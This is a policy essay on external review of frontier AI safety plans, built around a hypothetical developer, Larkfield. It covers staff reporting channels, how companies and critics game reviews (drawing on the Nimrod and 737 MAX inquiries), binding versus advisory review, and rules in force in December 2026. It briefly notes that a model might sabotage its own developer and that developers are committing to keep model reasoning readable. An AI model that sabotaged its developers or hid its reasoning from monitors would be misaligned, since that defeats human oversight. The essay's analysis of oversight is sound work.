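Employees are stakeholders with unusually good information. They can know that a filter was off, or that a manager softened a test result, months before any outsider could. They also risk more than other critics by speaking up.

Anthropic's policy has fairly detailed rules for staff reports of suspected breaches. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between recipients, one of whom is an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and says that its agreements with employees won't stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Since February, staff who are unsure whether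 something is a breach have also been able to ask informally.

The public may learn little from this. Anthropic must tell its board if a report proves true and involves a serious safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell anyone else. In July it also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full text of its risk reports, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. It says some material is too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. The remaining employees still get a lightly redacted version, but they are less able to notice what is missing from the public version.

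A dispute at OpenAI showed that written rules matter most when staff talk to outsiders. At the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the charge in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models'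 reasoning readable, and understood that senior managers supported this work.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, treats the dismissals as proof that companies will share only what suits them. It reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

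Whoever is right, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, their safest choice is to have none. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would also help an honest company, because it could then discipline someone for a real leak without frightening everyone else.

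California law requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and forbids them to punish staff who report catastrophic risks. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkfield, they might not cover an ordinary engineer who noticed that the filter was off.

Staff can also speak together, which makes it harder to single anyone out. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which supports part of Anthropic's case for changing its policy. The number of signatures doesn't prove them right,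 but many of them would probably lose money if their companies slowed down, so their concern is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Larkfield's organiser should get the company to promise in writing that any employee may speak to the reviewers in confidence, and should give staff a way to contact them that doesn't go through Larkfield. If the internal channel received no reports last year, there may have been nothing to report, or staff may not have trusted it. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year and whether they had reported it. If 30 employees said they had seen one but the channel had received no reports, the reviewers would know the channel wasn't working.

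## How reviews are gamed and how it shows

A company with honest reviewers and a working channel for staff can still steer a review towards the answer it wants without lying. It can choose what the reviewers look at, how long they have and which of their comments it repeats afterwards. Critics and rivals can distort a review too. Official inquiries into two aviation disasters showed in unusual detail how a safety review can look complete and still miss the fatal fault.

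### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that this safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

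The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod safety case. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of those involved treated the job as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, though that record showed only that such a fire was rare.

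The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the resulting errors. BAE said the danger zone had a system for detecting and putting out fires, but it had none. BAE also thought the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, although crews used it throughout the flight. It expected a fuel coupling to leak once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have corrected these errors, but very few of them knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

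BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. It accepted the work and later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".

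The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the crucial meeting, then approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. There is some doubt about where the fuel came from, because most of the wreckage disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely was a leaking coupling. BAE had missed the first danger and badly underestimated the second, so the criticism of the safety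 case holds whichever was the source.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases in future, with a major role for crews and engineers. If Larkfield paid a consultancy to write its plan, its own staff might never learn which safeguards the plan relied on. Larkfield should write the plan itself but still let outsiders look for flaws in it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike QinetiQ, which failed to read the documents, officials reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX read many documents but never combined the information in them. Two of the new airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

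Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

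The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what the FAA missed:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA.
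- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan.
- On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it either.
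- In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked a colleague what would happen if the sensor was faulty. The colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, reached a similar view in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the documents that Boeing submitted. Separate groups inside the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, and Boeing had not updated some of the documents after the redesign. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular technical issues, but none on MCAS. The team thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the part of the tail that MCAS moved could overpower the part that pilots use to raise the nose.

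Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly, by name, and had described it as "new". The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. Larkfield could similarly describe a new ability to plan laboratory work as "an extension of existing biology tutoring", and a reviewer who had already approved the tutoring might not look again.

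The committee's report has a political slant, since Democratic staff wrote it and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its main findings have support from outside the Democratic Party. The Transportation Department's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the aircraft's recertification after the crashes.

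The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An auditor who checked only that each step was done would therefore have passed the 737 MAX. Haddon-Cave criticized audits of military safety cases because they tended to examine the procedure and ignore the substance.

The international team thought that even a high level of delegation can be safe if the regulator supervises it well, but the FAA office responsible for Boeing had too few experienced specialists. The FAA had at first kept the job of approving two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it handed that job to Boeing in the last few months before certification. AI developers will also have to run most of their own tests, so an organiser should choose a few claims that outsiders always check, and refuse to hand those checks back to the developer when time runs short.

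### Moves by the company

Narrowing the scope is probably the easiest way to steer a review. Suppose, with invented numbers as in all of these examples, that Larkfield asks its reviewers to test the filter on its website, where 2 attempts in 100 get through. A tenth of all conversations arrive through business customers' software, which has no filter. If attackers divided themselves in the same way, the overall rate would be:

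0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

That is almost six times the figure in the review, and an attacker who knew about the unfiltered route would always use it. Reviewers can spot this by comparing the plan's main conclusion with their instructions. If Larkfield claims that the model is safe but has asked them only about the website, the instructions are too narrow. The review should list everything it excludes, and one reviewer should trace a dangerous request through the entire system, a kind of check that nobody at the FAA did for MCAS.

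A short deadline has a similar effect, because reviewers who have only a week will read the summary and trust the rest. The warning signs are a launch date that Larkfield announced before the review began and documents that arrive late. The agreement should start the review period only when Larkfield has delivered everything on the agreed list. If Larkfield won't move its launch, the reviewers should thoroughly examine one claim that the safety plan depends on and say which others they had no time to check.

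Larkfield could also overwhelm the reviewers with documents. If it handed over 12,000 pages, one person reading a page every two minutes for six hours a day would need 67 working days. Seven reviewers could divide the pages and finish in under ten. But then one reviewer might read how the filter flags accounts and another how staff choose accounts to examine, and nobody would notice that the second safeguard depends on the first.

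Haddon-Cave thought that some military safety cases were long partly to justify the consultants' invoices and give the report a "thud factor". In a padded plan, trivial hazards get as much space as deadly ones, and the answer to a question is often a reference to another folder. Reviewers should insist on a short argument that links each claim to its evidence. They should also keep the right to search the full archive, since a summary can hide as much as a long report. Tracing a few randomly chosen claims back to the original data would show whether the links can be trusted.

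Replacing a measurable threshold with a vague one is easier to spot, provided somebody keeps the old version. If 17 of 30 novices in Larkfield's next trial planned the laboratory work, the model would exceed its threshold of one half. Larkfield could avoid saying so by changing the threshold to "a substantial increase in novices' ability". The change may be justified, for example because the old threshold measured the wrong thing. The fair test is to make Larkfield judge the same result by both versions and explain any difference. Removing a number just as a model approaches it is also more suspicious than removing it a year earlier.

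Shopping for a friendly reviewer works even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a weak plan has a 30 per cent chance of satisfying any one firm, and the firms judge independently. If Larkfield shows a draft to four firms and hires whichever likes it best, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Outsiders see the favourable review but don't learn about the other three firms. An unexplained change of reviewer is a clue, but often there will be no such change. Assigning reviewers by lot, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, would stop Larkfield from choosing its own. Otherwise, Larkfield should announce each review before it starts, so that outsiders know about any it later abandons.

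A company can also misuse a good review after it is finished. If the reviewers tested only the filter, Larkfield might still advertise that "independent experts have confirmed our model is safe". Readers should be wary of any endorsement that doesn't mention what the reviewers examined and when. The best defence is for the reviewers to write the summary themselves and for the contract to require Larkfield to quote it in full. They might write, "We tested the March filter with 100 attempts on the website. We did not assess how dangerous the model is without it." The contract should also let the reviewers correct Larkfield in public.

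The promise of future access is the hardest tactic to detect, because it may be no more than a friendly remark. A manager could tell the reviewers that Larkfield hopes to work with them on the next model, then mention that colleagues found the fourth chapter of their draft unfair. The reviewers would know what they could lose, even though nobody had threatened them. They should agree on the next round of access before Larkfield sees the draft, or agree that there won't be one. They should also keep the first draft and record the reason for every later change. If a "critical" problem became "significant" because Larkfield supplied new data, the data will be in the record. An editor from outside the team should decide whether the change stands if the only recorded reason is a phone call.

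### Moves by critics and rivals

Reviewers and campaigners sometimes gain from making a plan look worse than it is, because a frightening result attracts press coverage and donations and may help pass a law they favour. A critic of Larkfield might announce that "anyone can get past the filter in minutes" when paid specialists succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts. Such exaggeration shows when a headline goes further than the evidence, or when a critic's verdict stays the same after the company fixes the problem. Critics' claims should face the same checks as Larkfield's. The critic should publish the method and the number of failed attempts, disclose any policy aims, and print Larkfield's reply beside the accusation.

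Larkfield should begin its reply by acknowledging what the critic got right. It could confirm the two successes, say how long each took, explain what it has changed and invite the critic to try again. It should not attack the critic's motives, because a campaigner who wants publicity may still have found a hole in the filter. If the critic has exaggerated a probability, Larkfield can ask for the assumptions behind it and show how the figure changes when measurements replace them.

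Rivals, by contrast, have an incentive to delay Larkfield. A competitor that needs three more months to finish its own model could send 300 questions on the last day of a consultation and demand a new trial, then send another 300 when Larkfield answers. But the organiser shouldn't simply ignore a rival, because it may understand the technology better than anyone else outside Larkfield.

The organiser can ask every objector to name the claim in dispute and the result that would change the decision. A rival who writes that "the trial is too small to detect a rise from 10 to 30 per cent" has met this test, whatever its motive, but one who asks for "further study" has not. A fixed closing date for objections also helps, with an exception for new evidence against a claim the plan depends on. Meanwhile, Larkfield should repair any weakness in the filter that both sides acknowledge, without waiting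 for the dispute about the trial to end.

Some critics demand proof that no plan could supply. For example, someone might ask Larkfield to prove that its model will never help a terrorist. Larkfield already needs about 3,000 successes in a row to support the claim that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. It would need about 3 million for 1 in a million, and no number of tests could show that the rate is zero.

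Haddon-Cave endorses a better standard from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They point out that no system is absolutely safe, so a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. Larkfield could reply to its critic by stating its limit, the evidence that it stays within that limit, the remaining risk and the result that would make it withdraw the model. The critic can still object that the limit is too high.

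Experienced officials can misunderstand a safety standard in good faith. After the Nimrod crash, a coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the air force had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave found that the coroner had based this recommendation on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable", the British standard for how far an organisation must reduce a risk.

Companies can also abuse this point by dismissing every criticism as a demand for certainty. Larkfield might do this even with the request for a trial with 80 people in each group, which it could easily afford. Before calling a demand impossible, it should ask the critic what evidence would be enough. If the critic can name evidence that Larkfield can obtain at a reasonable cost, the demand was fair.

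### Deliberate gaming and honest bias

Reviewers can rarely tell from the signs of gaming what anyone intended. Suppose they find ten mistakes in Larkfield's report, and nine of them make the model look safer. If each mistake had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine favouring Larkfield would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. The report is probably biased, but an employee who sincerely believed in the model would produce the same pattern by checking bad results carefully and accepting good ones with little scrutiny.

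Haddon-Cave found both kinds of failure in the Nimrod case. BAE deliberately kept quiet about unfinished work, while the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" seems to have been sincere. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting are good evidence that it planned to avoid extra scrutiny. But the House committee says it is "difficult to know" whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone when it later removed MCAS from the manuals and did not disclose the simulator result.

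Reviewers should therefore report what happened and say nothing about motives unless they have documents or testimony. They can write that Larkfield changed the threshold two weeks after the trial, which Larkfield then has to explain. If they add that it did so to hide the result, they might be unable to prove it, and the argument over that accusation could easily distract everyone from the threshold.

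Penalties and declarations of interest mainly deter people who know they are doing something wrong. They would have done little about an engineer who was certain that the Nimrod was safe. Other measures work whatever the motive:

- The company and the reviewers fix the questions and thresholds before anyone sees the results.
- The people who mark the novices' laboratory plans don't know which novices had the model.
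- The reviewers check original data, and choose at random which claims to trace.
- Someone who uses or maintains the system every day checks the description of it.
- One reviewer has the job of assuming that the plan has failed and working out how.

The last measure reverses the assumption that ruined the Nimrod safety case. It also needs someone skilled at attacking arguments, a skill Kelly says organisations often overlook when they train people to write safety cases. Critics should use the same measures, since a researcher who has worried about pandemics for twenty years may find it just as hard to notice evidence that a model is harmless.

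| Move | Visible sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the scope | The plan's main claim goes beyond the reviewers' instructions | List the exclusions and have one reviewer follow the whole system |
| Setting a short deadline | The launch date comes first and documents arrive late | Start the clock on full delivery and name the unchecked claims |
| Supplying too much paper | Answers lead only to more folders | Require a short argument and trace random claims to the data |
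| Making a threshold vague | A number disappears as a model approaches it | Judge the same result by the old and new versions |
| Shopping for a reviewer | The company changes reviewers without explanation | Assign reviewers by lot or announce every review at the start |
| Overstating an endorsement | A quotation has no date or scope | Make the company quote the reviewers' own summary in full |
| Hinting at future access | Criticism softens without new evidence | Settle access before the draft and record every change |
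| Exaggerating a danger | The headline goes further than the evidence | Publish the method, the failed attempts and the company's reply |
| Using consultation to delay | New objections arrive with no bearing on the decision | Set a closing date and ask what result would change the decision |
| Demanding impossible proof | The critic can't name any evidence that would be enough | State the limit, the evidence and the remaining risk |

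## Turning findings into decisions

Suppose Larkfield's reviewers report that they are uncertain whether the model would help a real attacker. If the review is voluntary, Larkfield can thank them, release the model on Monday and change nothing. Stronger arrangements could have one of three other results:

- Larkfield has to answer each finding in public within 30 days and give its reasons for rejecting any.
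- Larkfield can release the model on conditions. For example, it might sell only to verified laboratories until it has finished the trial with 80 people in each group.
- Larkfield can't release the model until it has settled the reviewers' doubt.

The organiser should decide before the review begins what result each kind of finding leads to. One simple rule is that a critical problem with a claim the safety plan depends on stops the release, while a significant problem allows it with conditions. Without such a rule, a company with a launch date will be tempted to argue that any problem the reviewers found is only significant. Each condition also needs a test for when it can be lifted, or temporary limits could last for years or lapse unnoticed.

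### Advisory and binding review

The FDA usually follows the advice of its drug advisory committees, which can't approve or reject anything themselves. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions and found that they matched 88 per cent of the time. The FDA approved new drugs after 97 per cent of favourable votes but turned them down after only 67 per cent of unfavourable ones.

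An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, covering 2008 to 2015, found that the agency disagreed with its advisers in 22 per cent of cases and was usually stricter than they were when it did. Whether the agency or its advisers are more lenient therefore seems to depend on the period and on which decisions researchers count.

Neither study shows how much influence the committees have. The FDA's own staff see the same data, so they might have reached most of these decisions without any advice. The FDA also has some choice over which drugs go to a committee, so it can often avoid asking for advice when that would be inconvenient. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

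Decision-makers can also respond to a review by relying on an argument the reviewers did not assess. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. Seven months later, the FDA approved the drug on a different ground, that it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three members resigned in protest. Larkfield could do something similar by dropping its criticised trial and relying on a new argument that nobody outside the company has read. A company that changes its main argument after a review should have to send the new one to the reviewers.

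American nuclear law makes expert advice harder to avoid. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that it had too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe there. According to George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker's history *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the commission allowed construction anyway and at first kept the letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent and requiring it to review every application to build or run a power reactor and to publish its report as part of the official record. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant at Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

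The committee still can't veto a licence, but the regulator has to hear from it before deciding, and anyone can read the objections the regulator overrides. Even this protection depends on political support. In May 2025, an executive order told the regulator to cut the committee to the minimum the law requires.

Giving reviewers a veto would be stronger, but it would let a private reviewing firm decide how much risk the public takes. A public regulator should make that decision after considering the reviewers' findings. Where no such regulator exists, a company can at least require its board to approve any release that goes against a review and to publish its reasons.

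A company can also give outsiders a veto over a narrow class of decisions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample text that developers can adapt, though METR does not present it as its ideal. Under this framework, outside assessment generally "may inform decisions", but the rule is stricter for a model that can complete a working day's worth of machine learning research half the time, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. Before using such a model, even internally, the company needs a safety case approved by both a governance board and an outside organisation.

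### Before or after release

A review that arrives after release can improve the next plan, but it can't undo the risk people have already faced. Suppose Larkfield releases its model on 1 March and the review arrives on 1 July. If the trial missed a dangerous ability, about seven of the year's twenty attackers would have tried by then. Each would have a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the filter misses 2 attempts in 100, so the chance of an outbreak in those four months would be about 0.7 per cent, nearly seven times Larkfield's limit for the whole year.

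A review after release is still useful if Larkfield runs the model on its own computers, because Larkfield can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can't do either for copies people have downloaded, so for open models, only a review before release can affect who gets the dangerous ability. If a model might sabotage its own developer, a review just before release is too late, because the danger starts when staff first use the model.

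The main objection to compulsory review before release is that delay also does harm. If Larkfield's model would help hospitals diagnose patients, some people will suffer during the review. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulation, and they add that reviewers have lopsided incentives. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face a congressional hearing, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Reviewers who fear blame will therefore ask for further studies.

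The usual remedy is a deadline, but deadlines have drawbacks too. Since 1992, the FDA has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, rushed reviewers miss things, so the clock on a review of an AI safety plan should stop whenever the company is late with evidence.

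Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-week review costs Larkfield's users $40 million in lost benefits. There is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the plan, the reviewers would find half of such flaws, and an unrepaired flaw means a 2 per cent chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of lives saved is:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 5

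American agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so the review is worth about $65 million, which justifies the $40 million cost of the delay. If the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 per cent, the review would save one life on average and would not be worth that cost. This supports compulsory review for the most capable models and a lighter check for the rest. Starting the review during the company's final tests would reduce the cost further.

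Reviewers' worry about blame can lead them to say no to protect themselves, which is a reason to design their job carefully. Larkfield's own managers have the opposite bias, since they lose money every week the model goes unreleased. Reviewers also have less reason to say no defensively if they give probabilities and leave the decision to someone else.

### What the rules require in December 2026

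None of the main rules and agreements now on the books lets an outside reviewer stop a release.

| Rule | State in December 2026 | Outside review | If the company ignores a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required, but the company must disclose how far it used outsiders | No penalty unless it also breaks the law or its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No independent audit | No penalty unless it also breaks the law |
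| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance | Possible fines for the breaches themselves |
| EU code of practice | In use by the companies that signed it | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | The European Commission can act under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with its first deadline on 31 December | An external auditor | No legal penalty |

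California's law makes companies write down what they do and then holds them to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider examined its model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

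Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain that the law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

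A developer that skips the audit or hides the report faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. These fines don't apply to rejecting the auditor's recommendations. But the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer found to have broken a promise in its framework may also have broken the law. Cooley warns companies that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". Only the attorney general can sue, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill gives private citizens no right to do so. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

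Besides covering compliance, the EU code requires a company that signs it to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company includes any outside reports in its submission to the EU's AI Office, or explains why it has none.

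The company doesn't have to agree with the evaluators. But the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026, can require safeguards or restrict a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

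President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord set no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

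These dates are close, so it will soon be clear whether the companies keep their word. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later, before the auditor has found anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the gaps are real. A company could keep the promise with either a thorough investigation or a week of paperwork.

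Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes an agreement that no court can enforce as "morally binding". A June executive order is also voluntary and invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to block a launch.

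Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of which was law in early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
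- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, also uses independent organisations. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them.

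The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

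The SAFE AI Act comes closest to binding review before release, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, so until the rest took effect, officials could halt a dangerous model but would have little of the new testing to help them identify one.

### Keeping promises and making good ones

The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance review, which checks whether a company did what it promised and what the law requires. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines how outsiders could do this for developers' safety frameworks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues expect these reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect extra costs, a risk of leaks and some damage to a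 company's reputation if the findings are bad. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company can start small.

A compliance review of Larkfield would check whether the filter was on for every account. If 1 per cent of conversations came from contractors whose accounts had no filter, an auditor who checked 300 conversations at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unfiltered conversation. If Larkfield supplied only customers' conversations, the chance would be zero, so the auditor has to draw the sample rather than Larkfield.

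A good auditor doesn't need to know any biology to check whether Larkfield kept its promises. Deciding whether a filter that misses 2 attempts in 100 is good enough requires specialists, a risk limit and an argument about attackers. The two reviews can easily have opposite results, because Larkfield could keep its promises and still have an inadequate filter, or break a promise that had no effect on safety.

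Compliance reviews can also encourage companies to promise less. Larkfield can fail an audit if it writes that it "will" test every model before release, but not if it writes that it "may" do so. Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that most of the material changes weakened or removed commitments, even before any audit was compulsory. Illinois reduces the temptation a little by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Auditors could do more by listing every promise too vague to check. A report that Larkfield had kept all twelve of its testable promises would look much less impressive if it also listed thirty untestable ones.

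### Keeping a record

Even an accepted recommendation may never be carried out if nobody follows up on it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot order changes, but the law requires the Transportation Department to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The department must say whether it will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and explain any refusal. The board then publishes its opinion of the response, using labels such as "Open—Acceptable Response" and "Closed—Unacceptable Action".

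Larkfield's organiser could keep a similar log. These entries are invented:

| Recommendation | Larkfield's reply | Outcome after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trial with 80 people in each group | Accepted | Done, and the results are public |
| Examine 2,000 accounts a month that the filter did not flag | Accepted in part, with 200 a month | Open, because staff have examined only 150 in total |
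| Put the filter on business customers' software | Refused, because customers have their own controls | Closed without action, and the reviewers still disagree |

The next review should begin with this log. Someone outside Larkfield should decide when an entry is closed, since the company might count a plan to hire staff as having hired them. The proportion of recommendations that Larkfield accepts is a poor measure of success, because reviewers can raise it by recommending easy changes, and because it gives a corrected typing error the same weight as the third entry, which matters more than a dozen such corrections.

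The organiser should keep a record of the reviewers' judgements too. Before the larger trial, each reviewer could state the probability that it will find a significant benefit from the model. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Score = average of (p − o)²

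If a reviewer gives three events probabilities of 90, 70 and 20 per cent and only the first two happen, the reviewer's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.05. This score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The same record should include the company's forecasts, especially when its conclusion depends on models it has not yet built, as Anthropic's did in November 2026.

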